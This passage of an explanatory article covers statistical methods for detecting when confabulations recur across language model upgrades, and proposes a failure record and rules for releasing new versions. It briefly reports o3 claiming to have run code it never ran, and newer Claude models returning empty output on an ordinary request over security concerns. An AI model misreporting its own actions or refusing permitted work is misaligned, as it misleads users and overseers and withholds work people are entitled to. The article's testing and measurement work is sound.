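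Transluce also documented o3 claiming to have done things it hadn't. For instance, the model said it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer. This is only weak evidence for Chowdhury's hypothesis, although TechSpot presents it as support. It shows that o3 confabulated, which the PersonQA scores had already shown, but not which stage of training was responsible. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing copies of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning.

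The o3 scores don't show that reasoning causes confabulation, though people often cite them as evidence for this. Both o1 and o3-mini are also reasoning models, and their hallucination rates were half of o3's or less. The increase from o1 to o3 may have come from more reinforcement learning, different training data, a different base model, or a greater readiness to answer. The hallucination rate alone doesn't show whether the additional false answers replaced correct ones or abstentions.

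The same caution applies to GPT-5.1 and its legal citations. An upgrade changes many things at once, and the experiment with warmer models showed that even training for a friendlier tone can raise error rates. Evidence about reasoning has to come from comparisons that change only the reasoning. Yin and colleagues came close to this with their two training runs, one with reasoning and one without. Another way is to turn thinking on and off in a finished model. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' answers against a defined reference world, includes two such comparisons. On its hardest settings, thinking lowered the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 19.5% to 17.8%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 20.0% to 17.9%. These improvements are small, but they contrast with the rise in hallucination reported for o3.

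OpenAI's later models reversed the earlier regression more clearly on some tests than on others. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer false answers than o4-mini on SimpleQA, but GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5 only in some respects on AA-Omniscience.

*HalluWorld* allows a direct comparison between o3 and the much newer GPT-5.5, with thinking. On the hardest settings, o3 had the lowest average error rate of the models tested, at 15.5%, and GPT-5.5 averaged 17.1%. Each average combines 12 settings, and the two models differ widely on some of them. In one, o3 had an error rate of 13.7% and GPT-5.5 had 37.5%. In another, o3 had 26.2% and GPT-5.5 had 17.5%. Overall, GPT-5.5 did worse on five settings, better on five, and the same on two, where neither model made any errors. Similar averages are therefore little evidence that two models make the same errors. The researchers chose these settings because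 at least five models had done badly on them, so the results do not represent ordinary use.

### Following one false answer

These comparisons between versions all report rates or average effects, and none follows a single false answer from its first appearance through a fix to its return. They show that a company's newer model can confabulate more than its older one, as GPT-5.1 and o3 did, and that the best recent models rarely invent citations on some tests. A higher rate makes recurrences more likely, since there are more false answers that could match an old one. But the rate could rise even if none of the new false answers matched an old one.

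The most relevant evidence about specific content is still Churilov's list of package names that all five of his models invented, although those models were not successive versions of one product. If models from four companies invent the same names, two versions from one company probably do so at least as often. His study does not include a version in which a developer had fixed the error.

A direct study wouldn't be very difficult. Liu and colleagues already had eight versions in order of release, identical prompts and a reliable way to establish that a case does not exist. Researchers would then need to list every invented case by name and see which names disappear in one version and reappear in a later one. They would have to run each prompt many times per version, so that a name the model produces only occasionally isn't counted as fixed when it happens not to appear. They would also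 need to know why a name disappeared. If GPT-4o dropped it because it had learned a real case on the same point, that fix might last longer than one where it had learned to abstain.

Such a study would probably find more on some subjects than others. On Thai statutes, Claude Fable 5.1 invented no sections and Fable 5.2 invented one, so there is only one candidate for a recurrence. A model like GLM 5.3 Flash, which invents about one section in seven, would produce hundreds of false citations to follow if it cites as many sections as the Claude models do. Invented package names may be the best subject to study, because they are short and easy to match, and different models are known to invent the same ones.

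## How to tell a real regression from chance

The simplest way to compare two versions question by question is to count negative flips, which are questions the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. Researchers turn this count into a rate in two different ways, and call both the "negative flip rate".

Yan and colleagues calculate the regression rate by dividing the number of questions that flip from right to wrong by the number of questions in the test. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide only by the number of questions that the old version got right. If a test has 1,000 questions, the old version answers 700 correctly, and the new version gets 40 of those 700 wrong, the rate is 4% by the first method and about 5.7% by the second.

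- Over all questions, the rate is 40 / 1,000 = 4%.
- Over the questions the old version got right, it is 40 / 700 = 5.7%.

The gap between the two rates widens when the old version is weak. If it had answered only 200 questions correctly, the same 40 flips would be 4% of all questions and 20% of those it had answered correctly. The first rate measures how much of the whole workload got worse, and the second measures the risk of losing an answer that is right today.

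Yan and colleagues also define a relative rate, which compares the flips with the number to expect if the two versions made their errors independently:

relative rate = negative flip rate / ((1 − old error rate) × new error rate)

Two copies of a small image classifier, trained separately on the same data, had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%. If their errors had been independent, about 21% of the images would have flipped from right in the first copy to wrong in the second. Only 6.44% did, about 30% of the expected rate, so the copies shared most of their errors.

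### Why one answer per version misleads

One of Sheng and Lu's examples of a flip is a question about the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, and Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". Each model answered once, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. In principle, greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, so one answer per version would be enough.

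In practice, greedy answers vary too. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) asked a small Qwen model 3,380 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, then restarted the software and asked them again. About a quarter of the answers had different wording, and 1.38% changed from right to wrong or vice versa. Sending the same questions in a different order raised the second figure to 1.72%.

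Rounding can make a model give different answers to the same prompt. A server processes many requests together, and the grouping affects the order in which it adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the results. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can decide which one the software picks, and everything after that token may differ. On one math word problem, three runs reached the right answer, 26. Rane then turned on a speed feature that in theory leaves the output unchanged. The new answer matched the old one for the first 46% of its length, then added one word and ended at 13. Overall accuracy with the feature on changed by only 0.02 percentage points, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

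Such differences are more likely to matter in long answers. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems with long solutions, turning on features of this kind changed 4.5% to 6.5% of the grades. Routines that always add numbers in the same order removed the differences completely, but customers of commercial models usually can't choose which routines are used.

Most chatbots also pick tokens partly at random, which adds far more variation than rounding. If a version names the false case in half of its answers, two single tests of it will give different results half the time.

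### Ten tries at the lawyer's question

Suppose a tester gives each version the lawyer's request ten times, always in a new conversation, and counts the answers that name *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping*. The case appears in 9 of version A's answers, none of version B's, and 6 of version C's.

Version B's zero does not mean that the false answer is gone. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false answer in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

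upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Tries, all without the false case | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After ten tries without the false case, version B might still give it in about a quarter of its answers. After fifty, the rate could still be nearly 6%. For more than about 20 such tries, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 / n, where n is the number of tries.

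The tester also needs to know whether the increase from 0 to 6 could be luck, which can be checked with Fisher's exact test. Six of the 20 answers from versions B and C name the case. If both versions were equally likely to name it, each of the 38,760 ways to place those six among the 20 answers would be equally likely. In only 210 of them do all six belong to version C, a probability of 0.54%. It is just as likely that all six would belong to version B, so the two-sided p-value is 1.1%. This is below the conventional limit of 5%, so the tester can reasonably conclude that the false answer became more common.

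The same test gives a p-value of about 0.01% for the fall from 9 to 0, so the fix was real as well. The p-value for the difference between A's 9 and C's 6 is 30%. Version C may be somewhat better than version A, but ten tries each are too few to establish that.

Ten tries per version are enough to detect a confabulation that comes back often, but too few to reliably detect one that comes back only occasionally. If the other version gives the false answer in 0 of 10 tries, version C has to give it at least 5 times in 10 for the p-value to fall below 5%. If C's true rate were 20%, this would happen only about 3% of the time. With 50 tries per version, 6 false answers from C and none from the other version would bring the p-value below 5%, and the test would detect a true rate of 20% about 95% of the time.

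These calculations assume that the tries are independent. Ten answers generated with greedy decoding are nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than one. The result also applies only to the wording the tester used.

### Testing many questions at once

A developer who tests 100 fixed confabulations at the 5% level will get up to five false alarms on average, even if none of them has come back. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of questions. With 100 questions, each p-value must be below 0.05%, so the lawyer's question, at 1.1%, would no longer count as a regression.

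The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the questions it flags, usually to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values of all m questions from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 5% × k / m. The tester then finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, and flags the first k questions in the list.

With 20 questions, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.25%. If the lawyer's question had the smallest p-value and no other question passed, it would fail. But if four other questions had smaller p-values, it would be fifth, where the limit is 1.25%, and it would pass. The same p-value can pass or fail because one false alarm makes up a smaller share of the questions that pass when many others have clearly regressed.

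Often the better solution is to treat the first ten tries as a screen, then ask both versions each suspicious question another 50 times. If version B still never names *Tarrow* and version C names it 30 times, the p-value is far below one in a billion and stays significant after any realistic correction for the number of questions tested. The new count should leave out the first ten answers, because they made the question look suspicious. A tester who set out to check only the lawyer's question needs neither the correction nor the extra tries, because that is a single test.

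### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when a patient's questionnaire score changes slightly after therapy. The Reliable Change Index (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) divides the change by the variation expected from measurement error. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied the index to language models, treating each test question as a patient.

Cacioli compared two pairs of small open-weight models, Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, on 2,000 multiple-choice questions on physics, law, psychology and economics from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question ten times, with some randomness. Qwen3 can reason before answering, but Cacioli ran it with thinking off, so the comparison doesn't test an upgrade to a model that reasons.

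For each question, p is the share of the ten answers that were right. The index then takes three steps:

1. SEM = SD × √(1 − r), calculated for each model. SD is the standard deviation of p across the questions, and r is the reliability, a measure of how well one half of a model's ten answers predicts the other half.
2. S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²)
3. RCI = (p_new − p_old) / S_diff

A question has reliably improved if its RCI is above 1.96 and reliably deteriorated if it is below −1.96.

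| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen2.5 → Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

On these figures, item churn was 21% for Llama and 28% for Qwen, and average accuracy rose only slightly because much larger gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

I would be cautious about the exact figures, because the index sets a low bar here.

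For Llama, S_diff was 0.085, so a change of 0.167 counted as reliable, which means a change of at least two right answers out of ten. Many questions in the test were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly, and their lack of variation lowers the shared error estimate used for every other question. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores will differ by two or more in about half of all comparisons by chance. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.66 for 4 right answers out of ten against 6.

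Cacioli considers the shared estimate conservative, because separate estimates for easy and hard questions showed even more change. For questions of middling difficulty, the arithmetic above suggests the opposite. Cacioli accepts that a beta-binomial model, which allows the success rate to vary, would suit such data better. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that a model of this kind fitted results from its tests of AI agents better than a plain binomial one.

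### What shuffling the labels shows

A researcher can check the whole procedure with a permutation null, which involves shuffling the labels "old" and "new" at random, repeating the analysis many times, and seeing how much apparent change remains. Cacioli did this 1,000 times and set the limit at the count that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. For Qwen, the limit was 299 questions in either direction. The 306 improvements just exceeded it, but the 254 deteriorations did not, so Cacioli concludes that shuffled labels could have produced that many deteriorations.

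This weakens the finding that Qwen3 got worse on some questions, though perhaps less than it seems. One would expect a limit of 299 if the shuffling swapped the two versions' complete results on a random half of the questions. Such swaps keep the number of changed questions at 560 and shuffle only the direction of change, which gives about 280 each way. The smaller of the two counts could then hardly ever exceed the limit. If the shuffling worked this way, it tested whether gains outnumbered losses, not whether either exceeded the noise.

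The size of the changes is better evidence. On 84.3% of the 560 changed questions, or about 472, the number of right answers out of ten changed by at least four. Only 306 questions improved, so at least 166 must have lost four or more right answers. Even if every answer to the 652 Qwen questions on which a change was detectable had been a coin toss, chance would have produced a loss that large on only about 38, so most of these losses were probably real.

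The Llama result has a different problem, which is that the published counts conflict. One set has 426 changed questions and another has 591. The comparison with the shuffled labels uses the larger set, which has 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, but the comparison's limit of 229 fits only the smaller set. The smaller set has 220 improvements and 206 deteriorations, and neither count exceeds that limit.

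Cacioli also compared the index with single greedy answers from the two Llama models. The single answers showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 questions with a reliable change. They showed a change on 329 questions, but 83 of those (25%) had no reliable change. The 25% is a share of the apparent changes, although the abstract describes it as a share of unchanged questions. Some of the 42% may be noise that the index wrongly counted as change.

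### Regression toward the mean

Llama 3.1 did better than Llama 3 on most of the questions Llama 3 had answered worst, and did worse on most of those Llama 3 had answered best. Among questions that Llama 3 got right at most two times in ten, accuracy reliably rose on 163 and fell on none. Among those it got right at least eight times in ten, accuracy fell on 105 and rose on none.

Scores near zero tend to rise on a second test, partly because they have little room to fall. Regression toward the mean also produces this pattern. If a researcher picks questions because their first results were extreme, luck probably contributed to those results and usually won't repeat. The second results will tend to be closer to the average even if the model hasn't changed.

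Cacioli argues that the effect can't explain all of the change, since it should act the same way on every subject. But Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and improved in the other three subjects, while Qwen3 got worse in law and improved in the rest. This is a fair argument that some of the change was real, but it doesn't show how much.

Regression toward the mean matters for fixed confabulations because people notice a question when the model has just failed on it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving a particular false answer to each of 100 questions. A tester asks each question once and records the 30 or so failures. If the tester asks those 30 again, the same model will avoid the false answer on about 21, which will look fixed. In a third round, the false answer will reappear on about 6 of those 21, which will look like recurrences even though the model never changed.

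A tester can avoid this by asking version A the question many more times after the first failure and estimating its failure rate from only those later answers. The same precaution is useful with version B. If the tester selects questions because B showed no failures on them, some of those results will have been luck, and version C will look worse on average even if its true failure rate is the same.

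### Fifty tries on three GPT models

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that commercial upgrades change individual answers in both directions. In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu asked each of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times, for a total of 135,000 answers. They changed only the model's name between runs and kept the reasoning effort at medium.

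The questions came from three benchmarks. SuperGPQA tests graduate-level knowledge, Omni-MATH has olympiad mathematics problems, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. Xu and Wu counted a change as reliable only if it passed Fisher's test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and was at least 20 percentage points. A drop from 60% right to 45% right on a question would not count, even if it passed the test.

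| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
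| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons contain both gains and losses. In the six where the average rose, 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions reliably regressed. A developer who looked only at the average would have accepted all six upgrades and missed these regressions.

The permutation null is also more convincing here than in Cacioli's work. For each question, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 answers from the two versions, randomly split them into two groups of 50, and repeated the full analysis. In at least 95% of the 1,000 shuffles, no question passed the criteria. Shuffling individual answers removes any real difference between the versions, so this test does measure noise.

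The study also shows that comparing single answers is a poor way to detect regressions. Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random for each question and model. Of the 202 reliable regressions across the nine comparisons, 105 showed no change in the single answers and 10 showed an apparent improvement. The single answers also flipped from right to wrong 175 times, but only 87 of these flips were reliable regressions.

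The shares in the table would probably be lower on everyday questions. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because they couldn't detect a change on a question that every model always answers correctly. They rejected MMLU-Pro, where only 2 of 30 trial questions gave mixed results. The study also covers only one company's models.

### When the grader causes the regression

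IFBench has two official scores for each answer. The strict score checks the output exactly as the model wrote it, and the loose score repeats the check after removing some surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Almost the whole regression was therefore in formatting, which matters much more to a program that parses the output than to a person reading it.

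If a tester checks for an old confabulation by searching for the exact case name, the search misses other wordings. The results can then appear to show a fix and later a recurrence when only the wording has changed. Scoring answers by meaning avoids this, but the tester has to use the same scoring method for every version, since a new grading model could score the same answers differently.

### The same upgrade under two prompts

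How many regressions an upgrade causes can depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. They used the same two prompts, UMBRELA and EXAM, with successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. With UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. With EXAM, it rates how well the passage answers a list of questions about the topic, and the grade is derived from those ratings. A regression is a case where the older model's grade matched the human grade exactly and the newer model's did not.

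| Upgrade | Regressions with UMBRELA | Regressions with EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.5 Flash | 4.8% | 11.5% |

Neither prompt was safer in general. On the 2019 test data, the upgrade to GPT-5 Mini lowered accuracy with UMBRELA from 55.8% to 35.6% but raised it with EXAM from 39.0% to 45.1%. A fix that depends on a prompt may therefore keep working after an upgrade in one product and fail in another that runs the same model with a different prompt.

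Yu and colleagues describe the regression rates as shares of the older model's correct grades, but the numbers only fit if they are shares of all grades. For example, with UMBRELA, the regression rate was 6.7% going from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and 21.8% going back. The 15-point difference matches the gap in accuracy between the two models, as it must if both rates are shares of all grades. On that reading, GPT-5 Mini got nearly half of the grades wrong that GPT-4o Mini had got right with UMBRELA, rather than 28%.

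Each model graded each passage once. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini Flash runs three times on the 2019 data and found that average scores barely changed, but Rane's results show that averages can stay the same while individual answers flip. Noise can't explain a rate of 28%, but it might explain much of the 2.3% rate between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the older and newer models' reasoning on thousands of regressions within the Gemini Flash family. It classed 4.2% of the UMBRELA regressions and 7.9% of the EXAM regressions as hallucinations, in which the newer model invented a requirement that was not in the query or content that was not in the passage. Most of the rest were errors of judgement, such as giving too much weight to one keyword. These shares are approximate because the researchers checked only 50 of the classifications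 by hand.

### From wrong answers to one particular false answer

All of these studies score answers as right or wrong, so they count both an abstention and an invented case as wrong. If a real decision on late delivery existed but none of the lawyer's three model versions could cite it, each version would score zero out of ten, and a benchmark would show no change at either upgrade.

The same statistics work if the tester counts answers that contain the old false content, as in the 9, 0 and 6 above, instead of right answers. Separate counts of abstentions and other false answers are also useful. If version C names *Tarrow* 6 times, *Osgrove v. Lennick Carriers* 3 times, and abstains once, then 9 of its 10 answers are false but only 6 are recurrences.

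Xu and Wu have published all the answers they collected, so someone could do a first search for recurrences without querying the models again. The search would look for questions on which GPT-5.4 repeatedly gave one wrong answer, GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it again. The knowledge questions are multiple-choice, so versions would sometimes pick the same wrong option by chance, and a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is often a slip rather than a confabulation. But with 50 answers per version, the search could at least show how often a specific error disappears after one upgrade and returns after the next.

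## How to keep a record of fixed failures and rerun it at each upgrade

A search through published answers could show how often old errors return in general, but a law firm or software company needs to know whether the errors it has fixed in its own product have returned. It can check by rerunning the prompts that caused those errors whenever the system changes. To do this, it can keep a failure record that lists each past failure with its prompt, false answer, fix and results under every version tested.

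Programmers do much the same with ordinary software, writing a test for each bug they fix and rerunning all the tests after every change. This is harder with language models because they can answer the same question differently each time and word the same falsehood in many ways.

### From complaint to release decision

The procedure has eight steps.

1. Capture the failure. Save the whole prompt, any earlier messages and search results, the full answer, the model's exact identifier and its settings.
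2. Confirm it. Ask the same question at least ten more times in new conversations and count how often the false answer appears. Leave out the answer that led to the complaint, since it would inflate the rate.
3. Store it. Someone who knows the subject writes down what is false and which answers would be acceptable.
4. Apply the fix, and note whether it is in the weights, the prompt, the search step or a filter on the output.
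5. Confirm the fix. Ask the question again in the original words and in others, and check that the model still answers related questions that have known answers.
6. Rerun the entry whenever the model, prompt or search step changes.
7. Classify the result as a recurrence, a new confabulation or one of the other outcomes described below.
8. Decide whether to release the new version.

Having a language model write the acceptable answers is risky, because it might list *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping* as the right answer. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports a similar problem in ordinary software. When a language model wrote tests for code changes that contained faults, the tests treated 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults as correct behaviour, so the faulty code passed those tests and a corrected version would have failed them.

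Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, similarly recommends rerunning the tests when the model version, provider, prompt template or search ranking changes, or when the documents that the model searches get a major update. Zhou also recommends rerunning some of the tests periodically after release.

Periodic reruns are useful because a provider can change a model's behaviour without announcing a new version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite an Anthropic report on bugs in the service behind Claude Sonnet 4, one of which sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong place. They also saw a database function written by Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next. They suspect another silent change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so the difference could be due to chance.

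### An entry for the lawyer's request

The lawyer's request might have the following entry.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full request for a decision ordering a late carrier to refund the whole fee, with no earlier messages |
| False content | A decision called *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping* |
| Evidence that it is false | No result in two legal databases, with the date of the search |
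| Acceptable answers | An abstention, or a real decision that ordered such a refund |
| Matching rule | Both party names in any spelling, presented as a real case; the year and court may differ |
| Severity | High, because a lawyer might cite the case in court |
| Fix | Training examples of abstention, added for version B |
| Paraphrases | Three other wordings of the same request |
| Close variants | The same request about damaged goods; a question about what the court decided in *Tarrow* |
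| Controls | Five questions about real decisions on carriers |
| Set-up for each run | Date, model identifier, prompt version, search setting, reasoning effort and token limit |
| Grader | Version of the matching program and of any grading model |
| Raw answers | Every answer in full |

The entry also lists the results for each version. All the counts are made up, and those for the original request come from the earlier example.

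| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request, 10 tries: names *Tarrow* | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Original request: names another invented case | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Original request: abstains | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Three paraphrases, 30 tries: names *Tarrow* | 25 | 0 | 14 |
| Five controls, 50 tries: correct | 40 | 38 | 44 |
| Five controls: abstains | 2 | 7 | 1 |

Version B's fix worked in all four wordings and did little harm, since B still answered most of the controls correctly. Version C answered more of the controls about carriers correctly than either earlier version, but it lost the fix, so a developer who looked only at the controls would have seen only an improvement.

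The tester can classify each result with a few rules.

| What happens with the new version | Classification |
|---|---|
| It gives the old false answer, which the previous version reliably avoided | Recurrence |
| It gives the old false answer, and more tries show that the previous version does too | Never fixed |
| It gives a different false answer | New confabulation |
| It gives no false answer, but it also declines the controls | Excessive abstention |
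| It gives no false answer and does as well as before on the controls | Still fixed |
| It gives an answer that used to be right, but the facts have changed | Outdated entry |

One version can fall into two classes. Version C has both a recurrence, in *Tarrow*, and a new confabulation, in *Osgrove v. Lennick Carriers*.

### Recognising the old answer in new words

The simplest matching rule removes punctuation and searches for the two party names. It flags "Tarrow versus Quillby Shipping Ltd", but it also flags "I can find no case called Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping", which is the answer the developer wants. It misses answers that describe the invented decision without naming the parties.

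A rule based on meaning works better. The tester writes the falsehood as a sentence, such as "In *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping*, a court ordered a late carrier to refund the whole fee", and a grading model judges whether the new answer implies it. The sentence doesn't need to imply the answer in return. Farquhar and colleagues require each of two answers to imply the other, which suits short answers. But the stored sentence wouldn't imply a long answer that cites *Tarrow* along with three real cases, so a two-way test would miss the repeated falsehood.

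Published sources agree that a test's result shouldn't depend on how the model words its answer. Zhou checks whether the answer breaks a constraint, such as a ban on new factual errors, rather than whether it matches the earlier text. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial equipment, recommends replaying recorded faults at every model update and accepting the update if a separate validator approves the model's responses, whatever their wording.

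Grading models make mistakes too, so a person has to check a sample of their judgements. Parikh (2026) did this in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* for a study of how models respond to social pressure. A person labelled some of the conversations without seeing the grading models' labels, and Parikh compared the two sets using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was between 0.80 and 0.87 for most of the behaviours behind the main findings, but only 0.54 for one, models citing their own nature or rules. A tester could check a matching rule for *Tarrow* in the same way, with a sample that includes denials that the case exists and answers that name *Osgrove* instead.

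### Abstentions and control questions

An abstention and a correct answer both keep the invented case out of the lawyer's brief, but the record should list them separately. A fix that relies on abstention is easier to lose, because training that rewards answering can undo it. Scores that leave out abstentions can also mislead.

Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, found an example of this with video models. They used 506 pairs of videos, each with one physically possible scene and one impossible one, and had the model pick the possible scene under four different settings. If the four verdicts split evenly, the pair counted as undecided and was left out of the accuracy figure. When they changed how their test program scored Meta's V-JEPA 2, the number of decided pairs fell from 470 to 442. The model got 226 pairs right instead of 228, but its accuracy rose from 48.5%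 to 51.1% because fewer pairs were counted. A language model that started abstaining on hard questions could appear to improve in the same way.

Without control questions, a model that refuses everything would pass every test in the record. In Chishti and colleagues' trial, Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty output for one request because of security concerns, while the older Haiku 3.5 did what the prompt asked. An empty output contains no falsehoods, so a test that checks only for falsehoods would pass it.

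A good control has the same form as the original request but has a known answer. For the lawyer's request, one control might ask for the English decision that limited damages to foreseeable losses after a carrier delivered a mill shaft late. The answer is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), but that case is in so many contract law textbooks that a model that has become too cautious may still name it. For the other controls, the tester should choose real decisions that few texts mention but that version A or B usually gets right, so that the test can detect a decline.

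### Paraphrases and close variants

Paraphrases of a prompt show whether a fix depends on the exact wording, as fixes that only suppress an answer sometimes do. They also matter because an upgrade can change how a model responds to a particular wording. Parikh asked 45 models about choices such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Ending the question with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement by 25 percentage points on average. Compared with a neutral question, "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in early GPT models but lowered it by 28 in later ones. A lawyer who writes "There's a case on this, right?" may therefore get a different response after an upgrade, even if the upgrade added no legal knowledge.

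Close variants change the request slightly. If version B abstains on late delivery but invents a case about damaged goods, the fix was too narrow. A question about what the court decided in *Tarrow* instead tests whether the model accepts the name when someone else supplies it. The record should have separate counts for each type of question, because a failure on a close variant may be a new confabulation rather than the old one coming back.

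### How many tries an entry needs

If a version gives the false answer at a rate of p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True rate of the false answer | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |

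A false answer that appears in 20% of tries has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten tries. With the three to five tries per prompt that Chishti and colleagues used, the chance is between 49% and 67%.

A single answer of *Tarrow* doesn't prove a regression, so a tester who sees one should ask both versions the question another 50 times, as described earlier.

Spreading the tries over several wordings can also help. Suppose the false answer *Tarrow* returns 60% of the time under one of five wordings and never under the other four. Ten tries of the original wording can find it only if that wording is the affected one. Two tries of each wording have an 84% chance of finding it.

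A record of 200 failures needs 22,000 answers if each failure has one original prompt, three paraphrases, two variants and five controls, and each question gets ten tries. Entries on the same subject can share controls, which greatly reduces the total. Parikh's tests without coding agents cost a median of three cents per model, but those models gave mostly short replies, with reasoning off where possible. Long legal answers from a reasoning model would cost far more.

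In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose which test cases to rerun first, for developers who can't rerun them all. They tested it on language models that repair software. The method sorts the test cases into groups with related content, each of which the old version mostly passes or mostly fails. After an update, it runs a few cases from each group and estimates from the logs how much more likely the model has become to fail. The developer then tests the groups with the highest estimates first. On every dataset and testing budget, this found affected groups more effectively than testing in random order.

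The ranking uses details such as which files the model edited, which have no obvious equivalent in a question about court cases. Grouping is also less suited to confabulations. Muse and colleagues argue that a developer can learn little about the whole system from a single failure. That is reasonable for software repair, where one failure may be a fluke. But for a lawyer, one invented court case that keeps appearing is a serious fault even if the model handles every similar request correctly, and a test of only a few samples from the group could easily miss it. It would be safer to run every high-severity entry at each upgrade and use grouping only for the rest.

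### Rules for releasing a new version

Rerunning the record is useful only if the results affect the decision to release an upgrade. Zhou recommends that an organisation decide in advance which results block a release, which lead to further review and which start an incident response. A small change to a prompt might require rerunning only part of the record, while a new provider would require rerunning all of it. Zhou developed the framework partly from experience with an assistant in a clinical research platform. The framework has not yet been tested across several organisations, and it sets no specific thresholds.

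Chishti and colleagues propose setting a separate standard for each type of risk, so that a good result in one area can't make up for a failure in another. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and the security tests must find no violations. If a new version misses any of these standards, someone must review it before the company adopts it.

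Chishti and colleagues tried the approach by hand on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, all on coding and structured output. Several newer models failed at formatting even though the authentication and database functions remained stable. The trial shows that separate categories can reveal such problems, but it did not include confabulated facts. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition, and they don't settle how many runs are enough.

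A sensible rule might be that a confirmed recurrence of a high-severity failure blocks the release until someone has dealt with it, whatever the average score. A drop in correct answers to the controls should also lead to a review. Since no number of tries can prove that *Tarrow* will never appear, the developer could require that it not appear in 300 tries, which would put the 95% upper bound on its rate of appearance at about 1%.

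### When test questions leak into training data

If a developer publishes the record, its questions may end up in later models' training data. A model trained on the sentence "no case called *Tarrow v. Quillby Shipping* exists" may answer that question correctly and still invent a case when asked a different question. Publication could also make a model worse at the original question, since repeating the name makes it more familiar. Parikh warns that a fixed set of public prompts can enter training data and advises adding new ones alongside it.

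The remedy is to keep part of the record private and write a few new paraphrases at each upgrade. If version C does well on the old wordings and badly on the new ones, leakage is a likely cause. Another likely cause is that the developer trained the model on the record, which improves the results without necessarily fixing the problem.

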